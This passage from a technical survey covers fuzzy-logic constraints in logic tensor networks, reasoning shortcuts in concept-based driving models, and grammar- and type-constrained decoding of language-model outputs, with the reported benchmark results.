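The last row defines "if a then b" as "not a, or b". All three sets agree with ordinary logic when the values are exactly 0 or 1, but differ in between. For a photograph with 0.9 for "cat" and 0.6 for "animal", the rule "if cat then animal" scores 1 − 0.9 + 0.54 = 0.64 with the product operators, 1 − 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.7 with Łukasiewicz's and 0.6 with Gödel's.

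A quantifier combines the truth values of many cases a₁ to aₙ into one number. Badreddine and colleagues use two averages with an adjustable exponent p of at least 1:

- "for all": 1 − (average of (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)
- "there exists": (average of aᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1, "for all" and "there exists" are both plain averages of the truth values in the list. As p grows, "for all" approaches the lowest value and "there exists" approaches the highest.

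Training examples are also written as rules. To train a classifier, the designer writes "for all positive examples, A" and "for all negative examples, not A", and adds any background knowledge as further rules. Another average combines the scores of all the rules into a single satisfaction value. The loss is 1 minus this value, so training searches for the parameters that best satisfy the rules as a whole.

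### High satisfaction is not compliance

Suppose 99 of 100 photographs satisfy a rule completely and one breaks it completely. At p = 2, the setting that Badreddine and colleagues use for most of their training, the rule scores 1 − √(1/100) = 0.9. In ordinary logic, a "for all" statement with one counterexample is false. The score depends heavily on p:

| Exponent p | Score with 1 violation in 100 | Score with 1 violation in 10,000 |
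|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| no limit (lowest value) | 0 | 0 |

The score would also be 0.9 if all 100 photographs satisfied the rule to degree 0.9. For a rule such as "every positive example is a cat", that network would make no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5. The number of outputs that break the rule therefore can't be inferred from the satisfaction score. Badreddine and colleagues point out that a classifier that gets every example right with a confidence of 0.7 has a satisfaction of only 0.7.

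A very high p would make the score a closer measure of compliance, but it makes training harder. Badreddine and colleagues advise against focusing on outliers during training, because the optimiser then tends to get stuck and the network generalises poorly. They raise p to 5 when they query a trained network. Their training advice is reasonable for learning from noisy data, but someone who needs compliance cares most about the outliers.

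### The same rule in different words

Fuzzy operators, unlike semantic loss, can give equivalent formulas different values. If "it is a cat" has the truth value 0.6, the product operators give "it is a cat and it is a cat" a value of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, although the two statements mean the same thing. They give "if it is a cat, then it is a cat" a value of 1 − 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.76, although it is always true. Training would push that value up, which is possible only by making the network more certain that the photograph does or does not show a cat. These errors arise because the product operators treat the two mentions of "cat" as if they were independent events. Gödel's operators give the "and" statement the correct value of 0.6, but they also give the "if" statement only 0.6.

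The truth value of a quantified rule also depends on its wording. Badreddine and colleagues compare "for all x, if m(x) then f(x)" with "for all x that satisfy m, f(x)", which are equivalent in ordinary logic. In their example, f has values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 for three objects, and only the last two satisfy m. With a plain average, the first wording scores (1 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.833 because the object that doesn't satisfy m counts as a full success. The second wording leaves that object out and scores (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75.

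The gap can be much larger when the condition is rare. Suppose a network labels ten of 1,000 photographs "cat" with certainty but gives them 0 for "animal", and gives the rest 0 for "cat". At p = 2, "for all photographs, if cat then animal" scores 0.9, while "for all photographs labelled cat, animal" scores 0. The second wording measures the rule better, but it changes what the network learns. No training signal passes through the yes-or-no filter that selects the photographs, so this rule can train the network to raise "animal" on those ten but not to lower "cat".

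### Which operators a network can learn from

Training adjusts each output according to the slope of the score, which is how fast the score changes as that output changes. With outputs of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.6 for "animal", the product version of the rule has a slope of 0.9 for "animal" and −0.4 for "cat", so training raises "animal" and, less strongly, lowers "cat". The Łukasiewicz version raises "animal" and lowers "cat" equally strongly. Gödel's version uses only the larger of 0.1 and 0.6, so it raises "animal" and does not change "cat".

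A rule whose score is already 1 gives the network no training signal. For "if cat then animal", the Łukasiewicz score reaches 1 once the output for "animal" is at least as high as the output for "cat". This is reasonable, since the rule then holds at any threshold. But the same operators fail for "exactly one class". If a network ends in a softmax layer, its outputs sum to one, and the wording "at least one, and no two together" always scores 1, even when a digit classifier gives all ten digits the same probability. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy encodings of this rule and got scores of 1 or within 0.01 of it, so the rule gave the network almost nothing to learn from.

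Van Krieken and colleagues studied how a large collection of fuzzy operators behaves in training. According to Badreddine and colleagues' summary, many operators have slopes that shrink to zero or grow without limit, and some, like Gödel's, have a nonzero slope for only one input at a time. The product operators performed best among the sets in which "and", "or" and "implies" fit together by the usual logical definitions. Van Krieken and colleagues also proposed a modified implication, called sigmoidal, that did better than the others on several tasks with few labels.

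Even the product operators can fail to provide a useful gradient. The slope of "a and b" with respect to each input equals the other input, so if both are 0, neither receives a gradient, although the statement is completely false. Badreddine and colleagues avoid this by shifting the inputs slightly away from 0, replacing a with (1 − ε)a + ε for a small ε. They make similar shifts for the other operators and report that this matters in practice for stable training.

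### Digit sums and contradictory facts

The main test in Badreddine and colleagues' paper is addition with images of handwritten digits. The training data give the sum of each pair of images but not the digits. The rule requires that, for every pair with sum n, there exist digits d₁ and d₂ that add up to n, such that the first image shows d₁ and the second shows d₂. For a sum of 3, the possible pairs are 0 and 3, 1 and 2, and their reverses.

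In this task, an average represents "there exists" only loosely. If the network correctly reads a 1 and a 2 with certainty, one of the four pairs has the truth value 1 and the others have 0. The statement is true, but it scores 0.25 at p = 1 and 0.79 at p = 6. A higher p is closer to the meaning of "there exists", but it also pushes hardest on whichever pair scores highest, which is a matter of chance in an untrained network. A fixed p of 2 from the start gave poor results on two-digit numbers. Raising p gradually from 1 to 6 during training worked best.

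The table gives the percentage of correct sums on new images. DeepProbLog computes the probability of a logical statement instead of a fuzzy truth value. The plain network has to learn the sums without a rule for addition.

| Numbers added | Training examples | Plain network | Logic tensor network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit | 30,000 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 97.2 |
| One-digit | 3,000 | 70.6 | 93.5 | 92.2 |
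| Two-digit | 15,000 | 47.2 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Two-digit | 1,500 | 2.1 | 88.2 | 87.2 |

As with semantic loss, the rule helps most when examples are scarce. The logic tensor network's small lead over DeepProbLog means little. About one in five of its training runs got stuck at the start, so Badreddine and colleagues averaged the best ten of 15 runs for it and for the plain network, and they copied DeepProbLog's figures from its own paper.

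The strongest argument for fuzzy operators is that they need little computation. Each connective takes a few arithmetic operations, and no formula has to be compiled into a circuit. On a batch of 32 test examples, the logic tensor network took 3.4 milliseconds against 1.5 for the plain network on one-digit numbers, and 5.7 against 2.1 on two-digit numbers. But the computation grows with the number of objects a rule connects, since a rule about pairs of 1,000 people involves a million truth values.

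Fuzzy rules can also handle contradictions. Badreddine and colleagues used a standard example with 14 people, some of whom smoke, and the rules that smoking causes cancer and that friends of smokers smoke. The facts include a smoker without cancer, so no assignment satisfies all the facts and rules. A weighted model count would be zero, and a hard layer would have no valid output. The logic tensor network compromised by slightly altering some facts about two people and partly ignoring the rule about friends, which clashed with many facts. It also predicted cancer for the smokers in a second group, for whom it had no health data. Badreddine and colleagues controlled where the network could compromise by setting p = 6 for the rules that friendship is mutual and that nobody is their own friend, and p = 2 for the rest.

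Flexibility can make conclusions drawn from the trained system unreliable. Badreddine and colleagues tested whether "A or B" implies A. It does not, since B alone could be true. They started both values at 0 and trained on "A or B" in ten runs. The product version of "or" pushes both values up together, so every run ended with A and B both true, which made the implication appear to hold. They found the counterexample, with A false and B true, only by training towards a low value of A while keeping "A or B" satisfied.

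Few studies compare logic tensor networks directly with other differentiable logics, and those that do compare whole systems, which differ in more than their operators. *NeuPSL* (Pryor, Dickens and colleagues, 2022) compares three systems and a plain network on digit addition with only 40 to 80 different images, some of which appear in several sums. A repeated image must be the same digit in every sum, which narrows the possible answers. NeuPSL, which uses Łukasiewicz operators and searches for the most consistent set of answers when it predicts, was the most accurate in every setting. DeepProbLog also improved as images recurred. The logic tensor network and the plain network gained least, which Pryor and colleagues attribute to both learning and predicting separately for each batch of sums. When labelling papers in two citation networks, NeuPSL needed about four seconds, while DeepProbLog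 exceeded the time limit. This supports the claim that fuzzy logic takes little compute, though the result is for NeuPSL rather than a logic tensor network.

### Predicting how a process will end

*Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (De Santis, Park and Zanichelli, 2026) applies the method to records of real processes. The task is to predict which of two outcomes a case will have from its first events, such as whether a surgical patient will have complications. The rules concern the order of events, their timing and the attributes of the case. In one of the paper's examples, the network should predict complications if a patient over 60 gets no antibiotics within two hours after surgery.

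They used four public event logs, trained on the earliest 80% of cases and tested on the latest 20%, and averaged the results of five runs. The table shows the results for an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences. Scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, which combines the share of the network's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

| Method | Sepsis | BPIC2012 | BPIC2017 | Traffic fines |
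|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.6 | 52.4 | 69.5 | 66.9 |
| Logic tensor network, labels only | 69.1 | 53.2 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| Labels and all rules | 18.8 | 45.0 | 66.3 | 46.4 |
| Labels and rules, two-stage training | 75.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Adding the rules without safeguards made every result worse. On the sepsis log, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 21.4%, far below random guessing. De Santis and colleagues explain that the network raised its total satisfaction by satisfying rules vacuously instead of learning to predict.

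The remedy has two stages. For the first five passes through the data, the labels get a weight of 0.8 and the rules 0.2. The system then scores each rule by its average satisfaction on separate validation cases, lowers the score if satisfaction varies a lot between cases, and drops the rules that score below a cut-off. The second stage trains on the remaining rules for 50 passes. This beat ordinary training on all four logs, by 5.2 points on the sepsis log, 4.8 on BPIC2012, 1.2 on BPIC2017 and 1.3 on traffic fines.

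The selection step is a weakness if the rules are mandatory, because it keeps the rules that the network already satisfies well and evenly. A rule that holds completely in half the cases and fails completely in the other half scores at most 0.39, while one that holds to degree 0.9 in every case scores 0.9. De Santis and colleagues motivate their work with requirements that an organisation must never violate, even if its past records suggest otherwise, but a legal requirement that the network often breaks is a likely candidate for removal.

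A second test focused on cases that obey the rules, which made up 4% of the sepsis training data and 32% of the test data. Two-stage training reached an F1 of 90.0 in this test, against 73.3 for ordinary training. The rules provided information that the few training examples did not, although a test set with a higher share of rule-abiding cases favours a network trained on those rules. De Santis and colleagues say their method ensures adherence to the constraints, but they report only accuracy and F1, not how often the predictions obeyed the rules.

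### Rules about time and order

The original framework treats data as a flat collection of objects, which makes rules about sequences awkward to write. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) adds time steps, sequence positions, graph nodes and relations such as "next" to the language. Without these additions, it reduces to the original framework. Its main example is a set of short videos in which a handwritten digit gradually appears. One rule requires a digit that is complete in one frame to be complete in the next. Others require the digit to be incomplete in the first frame and complete in the last.

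Designers can also choose a different average for each dimension, such as a strict one over time and a lenient one over videos. Rinaldi and Serafini show p = 10 for the quantifier "for all time steps". In an eight-frame video, which has seven pairs of neighbouring frames, one complete violation of the "next frame" rule would then lower its score for that video to 0.18, compared with 0.62 at p = 2.

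## Traffic rules on driving networks: correct decisions from misread concepts

In a logic tensor network, only the examples and the rules connect the symbol "cat" with cats. Other systems that apply rules to learned concepts have the same weakness, and two driving datasets show how much depends on what people labelled.

ROAD-R adds logical requirements to the labels of driving videos, which describe what is in the scene. A requirement might, for instance, rule out a traffic light that is both red and green. A detector that scores each label separately can violate such a requirement. A compliance layer like Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's removes the violation, though it may keep the wrong colour. Training also supervises each label directly, so a network that reports a red light where there is only a pedestrian incurs a higher loss. This ties the "red light" label to actual red lights.

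BDD-OIA consists of frames from real driving scenes, about 16,000 of them for training. Each frame has labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and for 21 concepts that explain them, such as a red light, a person or a solid line on the left. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, trained networks on the action labels alone and used the concept labels only for evaluation. Their rules connect concepts to actions. For example, a red light or a person means "stop", and "stop" excludes "move forward". The network must learn what "red light" refers to only from whether the resulting action is correct.

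### Twenty-seven ways to be right

Marconato and colleagues count a wrong grounding as a reasoning shortcut only if it achieves the best possible score on the training labels, so neither longer training nor more examples of the same kind help.

Suppose the rule is "stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian", and the training frames contain all four combinations. When neither is present, the car may go, and the network must predict neither. The car must stop in the other three cases (a red light alone, a pedestrian alone, or both), and in each of them the network can predict any of the three and still make the car stop. This allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings from the scene to the predicted concepts. All 27 always give the right decision, but 26 get the concepts wrong in at least one case.

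The general count is a theorem with two assumptions: the image fully determines the concepts, and the concepts fully determine the decision. Let g be a true combination of concepts, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the rule that turns a combination into a decision. The number of mappings with a perfect score is then the number of functions α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

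If every combination occurs in training and the network can learn any mapping, a decision that follows from n combinations contributes a factor of nⁿ to the number of perfect mappings. In the example this gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27. For the BDD-OIA rules of Marconato and colleagues, their product is roughly 10⁹⁰³. A network that assigns some probability to each of two perfect mappings can also score perfectly, so two such mappings can give infinitely many optimal networks.

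The theorem does not give the probability that training ends in a shortcut, so Marconato and colleagues also measured it. They tested DeepProbLog, semantic loss and logic tensor networks on two small tasks whose training data covered every combination. One task was to add two handwritten digits, and the other was to decide whether an odd number of three bits are 1. They trained until each method had 30 nearly perfect models per task. On the bit task, every model had learned a shortcut. On the digit sums, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the semantic loss models and 100% of the logic tensor networks had learned one. Whether the method uses a penalty or a hard layer hardly matters here, because the ambiguity is in the rule.

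The shortcuts disappeared in both tasks when the network read each concept separately, for instance by seeing one digit at a time. In the driving example, if the "red light" output depends only on the light and the "pedestrian" output only on people, each output has four possible behaviours, so there are 16 possible pairs instead of 27 mappings. The empty road requires both outputs to be off when their object is absent. A red light alone then requires the first output to be on, and a pedestrian alone requires the second to be on, so only the correct pair remains.

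This remedy depends on the data. If red lights only ever appear together with pedestrians, a network that never reports a red light still gets every decision right, so training doesn't force it to report them. It is also harder to read the light and the pedestrian separately when they share one dashcam image than to read two digits from two images. Marconato and colleagues' network for BDD-OIA predicts all 21 concepts together from the same features.

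### The ambulance

A shortcut does no harm as long as the decisions keep depending on the concepts in the same way. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues imagine that engineers reuse the learned concepts in an autonomous ambulance, which is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency. The new rule is "if there is an emergency and no pedestrian, go".

The network described earlier predicts a red light whenever a person is in the road. If it also never predicts a pedestrian, its output in the ambulance means that the way is clear, and the vehicle drives on. This decision obeys both rules, given the network's predictions.

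The 27 mappings differ in what they would do to the ambulance, assuming that it stops for pedestrians:

- In 15 of them, the network misses the pedestrian in at least one kind of scene, and the ambulance drives on.
- In another 8, it always notices pedestrians but reports one at an empty red light, so the ambulance waits for no reason.
- In the remaining 4, including the correct one, the ambulance always acts correctly.

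On ordinary driving data all 27 score the same, so testing the car's decisions could not show a developer which one the network had learned. The car's explanations would also be wrong, since they would give a red light as the reason for stopping. In this case, changing the rule alone is enough to cause the failure.

### What each remedy removes

Marconato and colleagues extend the theorem to several remedies. Their formulas give the following counts for the driving example.

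| Added to the decision labels | Mappings left | Wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 26 |
| Concept labels for one of the three "stop" combinations | 9 | 8 |
| Concept labels for two of them | 3 | 2 |
| Reconstruction of the image | 6 | 5 |
| Training on the ambulance's decisions as well | 4 | 3 |
| Separate reading of each concept | 1 | 0 |

With reconstruction, a second network has to redraw the image from the reported concepts and some extra numbers for style. Two different scenes can then no longer get the same report, but the network can still swap them, reporting a lone pedestrian as a lone red light and the reverse. Training on a second task works better in this case. Three wrong mappings remain, but they only misreport whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is present, which changes neither vehicle's decision. However, this approach requires collecting the ambulance's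 decisions before the ambulance relies on the concepts.

A second task had an equally clear effect in an experiment by Marconato and colleagues, who showed networks three pairs of handwritten digits (0 and 1, 0 and 2, 1 and 3). With the sums 1, 2 and 4 as the only labels, a network can read 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 and still get every sum right. All three methods had an F1 score of 0.0 out of 100 on the digits. They scored between 37.6 and 78.1 with only products as labels, and between 98.3 and 99.8 with both sums and products.

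Other remedies were less effective in practice than in theory. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, training covers only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, and each pair is either all even or all odd. A network can get every sum right by reading 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and the odd digits as 6, 8, 0, 2 and 4. Marconato and colleagues count 49 mappings that fit all the sums, but their equations have only 36 solutions. In principle, labelling every 4 and every 9 leaves only the correct mapping. The table gives the F1 scores for the digits. All the networks read each digit separately, but that alone was not enough here.

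| Remedy on MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The entropy penalty pushes a network to use all ten digits about equally often. The labels for 4 and 9 failed on their own because the theorem counts only perfect solutions, which training may not find. DeepProbLog got stuck at an F1 of 84.9 on the sums. The logic tensor network reached 98.1 on the sums, but the concept labels interfered with its main objective, and Marconato and colleagues had reduced the labels' weight to a hundredth. With no remedy, semantic loss scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits, so nearly perfect final answers can accompany almost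 completely wrong concepts.

### Real driving frames

For BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog, the only one of the three methods that guarantees its actions obey the rules. The scores below are F1 averages over the four actions and the 21 concepts.

| Training on BDD-OIA | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
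| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Action and concept labels, entropy penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only, with the rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by 3. A developer who compares systems by action score would therefore choose the second row, whose concepts are worse than those in the last three rows. Marconato and colleagues chose their settings by the score on the final labels, as is common in the field.

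Shortcuts don't account for all of the missing points. Even a network that learned only from concept labels scored 60.3, perhaps because of the image features or the labels themselves. Marconato and colleagues found that annotators had often marked the concepts needed for "turn left" as absent when they were present, and concept labels didn't help with that action. The difference between 39.4 and about 60 is therefore a better measure of the damage done by ambiguous rules than the difference between 39.4 and 100.

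### Finding shortcuts before training

Since the ambiguity lies in the rules and the data, a developer can look for it before training a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a logic solver to do this. The developer lists the network's outputs, the concepts they should stand for and the rules, and the solver searches for any other assignment of meanings that satisfies every rule. For MNIST-EvenOdd it found 35 wrong assignments, which together with the correct one make up the 36 solutions above. If every digit must have a different meaning, only one wrong assignment remains, the swap of even and odd digits.

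Checking only whether two concepts can be swapped can miss shortcuts. In an example from Takemura and colleagues, three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2. The rules require the second output to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, with 0 counted as one more than 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks a rule, but shifting all three by one or two breaks none, so "1, 2, 0" and "2, 0, 1" are both shortcuts.

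In general, a wrong assignment is easy to check once found, but proving that none exists is coNP-complete. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. Finding the smallest set of extra facts from a given list that removes all the shortcuts is NP-hard. No known method for any of these three problems is fast in every case.

Takemura and colleagues tested eight tasks with up to 21 outputs, and the solver's search took about half a second or less on each. Repair was the difficult part. Their method takes a shortcut that the solver has found, fixes the meaning of one output that the shortcut misreads, and repeats until no shortcut is left. The four digit tasks needed one or two fixed meanings. BDD-OIA had at least 10,000 shortcuts, the limit at which the solver stopped. All 21 of its outputs needed fixed meanings, so the rules had not determined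 the meaning of any concept.

These BDD-OIA figures come from a handful of synthetic examples, and the full training data could rule out some of the shortcuts. The repair method also failed within 100 steps on two of the tasks, one with 8 outputs and one with 21. This is puzzling because fixing the meaning of every output should leave nothing ambiguous. The implementation may be the cause.

### Are a few labels enough?

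According to Takemura and colleagues' analysis, a few concept labels can sometimes rule out shortcuts by showing the network what its symbols mean. In one of their examples, two sums over four digits leave eight possible readings. Asking what the first output means reduces these to two, and a second question leaves one. In general, with k shortcuts and r concepts, a developer needs to ask at least log(k + 1) / log r questions. In the worst case, the developer has to ask about every output on which the readings differ.

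The theory assumes that a network learns a concept perfectly from its label, but the experiment with 4 and 9 contradicts this. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, changed the network so that a few labels have more influence. Their network turns each image into a point in an abstract space, as many image classifiers do. Each concept's prototype is the average of the points of its labelled examples. The probability of a concept is proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the image's point and the concept's prototype.

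Prototypes change how the rules train the network on unlabelled images. In an ordinary network, a rule violation leads to corrections for all the concepts that could be responsible, whether or not the image resembles them. With prototypes, the corrections are larger for concepts whose prototypes are near the image. Andolfi and Giunchiglia give the example of a dog image and the rules that dogs and cats are mammals, ducks are birds and sharks are fish. In the ordinary network, all four animals receive a correction of about 1.0. With prototypes, the corrections are about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and 0.0005 for "shark".

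On the synthetic MNIST-EvenOdd task, with one labelled image per digit, prototypes raised concept F1 from 4 to 96 for DeepProbLog, from 4 to 98 for semantic loss and from 5 to 95 for logic tensor networks. With an ordinary network first trained on the labelled images and more than 150 altered copies of them, the three methods reached only 55, 42 and 39. On synthetic puzzles with coloured shapes, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's score from 25 to 94, but the ordinary network with extra training images reached 91, so most of the gain there came from the labels. The score with prototypes fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 42 when two had none.

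On BDD-OIA, the remedy helped much less. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 frames, under 1% of the training set. The concept F1 rose from 8 to 16, but the spread between runs was 13 to 15 points, so the gain could be chance. Their figure for unaided DeepProbLog is far below the 39.4 that Marconato and colleagues reported, so the two sets of results are not comparable. The network did merge fewer concepts into one, and a measure of this collapse fell from 82% to 35%. Their proof that one label per concept can replace dense labelling assumes that images of the same concept end up nearest to the same prototype. That is plausible for digits, but a driving frame can contain a distant pedestrian, three cars and a traffic light, so it does not belong to a single group.

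### Knowing that a concept is ambiguous

Another approach is to accept that the network can't learn the right concepts and require only that it report its uncertainty. According to Andolfi and Giunchiglia, *BEARS* (2024) does this. It warns the user of shortcuts instead of trying to prevent them, and helps choose which examples to label.

In the driving example, a network that learned only what the training decisions imply would divide its probability equally among "red light alone", "pedestrian alone" and "both" whenever the car has to stop. In the ambulance, it would then assign a two-thirds probability to a pedestrian at every red light, whether or not one is there. This awareness of the ambiguity keeps the ambulance from hitting pedestrians if it stops whenever one is likely. However, the network still cannot tell pedestrians from red lights, so the ambulance will never use its permission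 to pass a red light.

Many systems can't represent even this much uncertainty, because independent outputs can fully satisfy such a rule only by being certain, as with semantic loss. Here the network has to assign probability 1 to a red light or to a pedestrian, although the evidence justifies neither. Marconato and colleagues note that the mixtures in the semantic probabilistic layer avoid this limit.

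Awareness is more useful for choosing which frames to label. When a network divides its probability in this way, those are the frames with a lone red light or a lone pedestrian. If the network learns those two combinations perfectly, three mappings remain in the table of remedies, and they differ only on frames with both. Two of them include the pedestrian in such a frame, while the third includes only the red light, so the ambulance drives on.

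## Grammar-constrained decoding of language models

A rule about the format of a text avoids the grounding problem because it concerns only characters, which a program can check exactly. Formats matter because other programs read much of what language models write. For example, a model that calls a tool such as a weather service has to write the tool's name and arguments in a form the service can parse. This is usually JSON, a notation for data with named fields, such as {"city": "Oslo", "days": 3}. A JSON schema states which fields a JSON text must have and what type of value each may hold. Grammar-constrained decoding makes a model's output follow a schema, or any other formal grammar, by masking disallowed tokens at every step.

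### From a schema to a mask

Suppose a schema requires one field, "age", with a whole number as its value. The engine, the program that computes the masks, works as follows:

1. It translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid texts. Here a valid text is {"age": followed by a number and a closing brace, and a number is one or more digits.
2. It turns the grammar into an automaton, a set of states with transitions that each consume one character. After {"age": 4 the automaton is in the state "inside a number", where another digit or the closing brace may follow.
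3. It runs the characters of every token in the vocabulary through the automaton from the current state. The tokens "1", "17" and "}" get through, while "years" gets stuck on its first letter.
4. It sets the raw score of every stuck token to minus infinity, which the softmax function converts to a probability of zero. The other tokens keep their relative probabilities.
5. The system picks one of the remaining tokens, and the automaton moves on to the state that this token leads to. The system may stop only in a state where the text is complete.

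*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) gives the exact definition behind step 3. A token v is valid after a text x if some continuation y makes xvy a complete text in the language.

A finite-state machine cannot track unlimited nesting, such as lists inside lists, because it has a fixed number of states. Context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves, describe such nesting. They need a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack that records what is still open. After "1", the stack records two open lists, so the token "" is valid and "]]]" is not. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes how the engine Outlines compiles a JSON schema into a finite-state machine, without a stack. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) uses a pushdown automaton. When the text so far fits several readings of the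 grammar, XGrammar keeps one stack for each and allows every token that at least one stack accepts. Its successor, XGrammar-2, uses an Earley parser, which keeps a list of all partly matched rules and how far each match has progressed.

### Tokens that cross the grammar's boundaries

Grammars are defined over symbols such as brackets, numbers and keywords, which often do not match a model's tokens. A single token may close both a string and an object, and a keyword may span several tokens.

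*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu et al., 2026) gives an example from a small logical language with the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor. If the model writes "b" and then "v", the parser does not advance, because it advances only when a symbol is complete. The engine therefore also runs a lexer, which tracks progress inside a symbol. After "bv", the lexer still has three candidates, so the next token can only begin with a, l or o.

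Tokens that run past the end of a grammar rule are the hardest to check, because their validity depends on the enclosing rules still open on the parser's stack. Dong and colleagues compute in advance, for each position in the grammar, which tokens are valid or invalid regardless of the rest of the stack. For JSON and the 128,000-token vocabulary of Llama 3.1, this left 1,134 tokens to check during generation. Looking ahead at which characters can follow the end of each rule reduced the number to 120.

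*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that misalignment between tokens and grammar symbols can significantly lower accuracy, and proposed an engine that enforces the grammar while interfering as little as possible with the model's token choices. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe a hypothetical case in which a model is about to answer "89,000" where the schema allows only digits. The mask blocks the comma, and the model may continue with zeros and write 890000, a valid number that is ten times too large.

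### Engines and providers

The main open engines are Outlines, Guidance with its llguidance library, XGrammar, and the grammar module of llama.cpp, a program for running models. Geng and colleagues tested them on thousands of JSON schemas from real software. The table's coverage columns give the percentage of schemas that the output obeyed. Medium schemas have 30 to 100 fields and hard ones 100 to 500. The last column gives the median time per token on the medium schemas.

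| System (early 2025) | Function calls | Medium schemas | Hard schemas | Time per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, schema in the prompt | 90 | 38 | 13 | 16.7 |
| Guidance | 96 | 69 | 41 | 7.6 |
| llama.cpp | 95 | 57 | 39 | 29.1 |
| Outlines | 95 | 29 | 3 | 46.6 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 52 | 28 | not comparable |
| OpenAI's structured outputs | 89 | 12 | 9 | not tested |

Guidance was faster than the model alone because it can skip generation steps, for instance by inserting text that the schema fully determines. Outlines was also slow to start, taking a median of eight seconds to compile a medium schema. OpenAI ran its own model, so its row is not directly comparable. OpenAI accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, but every output for those obeyed the schema.

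Some engines enforce less than the schema requires. Geng and colleagues also ran the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features. XGrammar allowed at least one invalid text in 38 categories and Guidance in one, although Guidance rejected schemas in far more categories than XGrammar. A mask is therefore a hard constraint only on the part of the schema that the engine implements, so it is still worth checking the finished text with a separate validator.

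Since then, developers have concentrated on agents, which may choose among hundreds of tools, each with its own schema. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, gave each request a random selection from 1,908 tools. No complete grammar recurred, so storing whole compiled grammars did not help. With 100 tools per request, however, about 80% of the grammar parts had occurred before, so XGrammar-2 stores the parts instead. The model writes freely until it produces a tag that opens a tool call. XGrammar-2 then applies that tool's schema until the call ends. In the developers' own tests, it compiled a request's grammar in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for XGrammar, and a full serving test ran within 6% of the speed without constraints. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving models, now include the engine.

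The large providers offer the same technique as a service: OpenAI has Structured Outputs, Google has a response schema, and Anthropic has JSON outputs. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested all three by having six models from 2025 fill in schemas from 35 PDF documents. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 attempts gave valid JSON. With the structured mode on, only 77 did.

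Most of the net loss of 30 valid outputs came from one rejected schema, and the masks did not produce broken JSON. Each provider supports only part of the schema language, and all three rejected the schema for résumés, which had produced 26 valid outputs in prompt mode. When a provider accepted the schema, constrained decoding sometimes helped a great deal. On research papers with long citation lists, GPT-5.2 got 51% of fields right with it and 6% without it. No model in either mode produced a valid output for a financial report with 369 fields.

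Software that advertises structured output may not use masks. *ClaimDB* (2026) notes that some leading agent frameworks only prompt the model to give its final answer as a tool call, even where masking is available. Prompting does not guarantee a valid answer, so the researchers had to rerun a test whenever the answer violated the schema.

### Code that passes a type check

A context-free grammar can require balanced brackets in a computer program, but it cannot require the program to declare a variable before using it or forbid adding a number to a list, because these rules depend on earlier declarations. Type-constrained decoding enforces them with a mask that also depends on the declared variables and their types.

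Suppose a function must return a number, the variable `name` holds a string, and the model has written `return name.` so far. The grammar allows any identifier next, but a type checker allows only operations that exist for strings, such as `length`, which gives a number, or `toUpperCase()`, which gives another string. The engine must allow `toUpperCase()` even though it returns a string, because `name.toUpperCase().length` is a number. It therefore has to search for a chain of operations from the current type to the required one, and may block a token only if no such chain exists. *ChopChop* states this completability condition for constraints in general.

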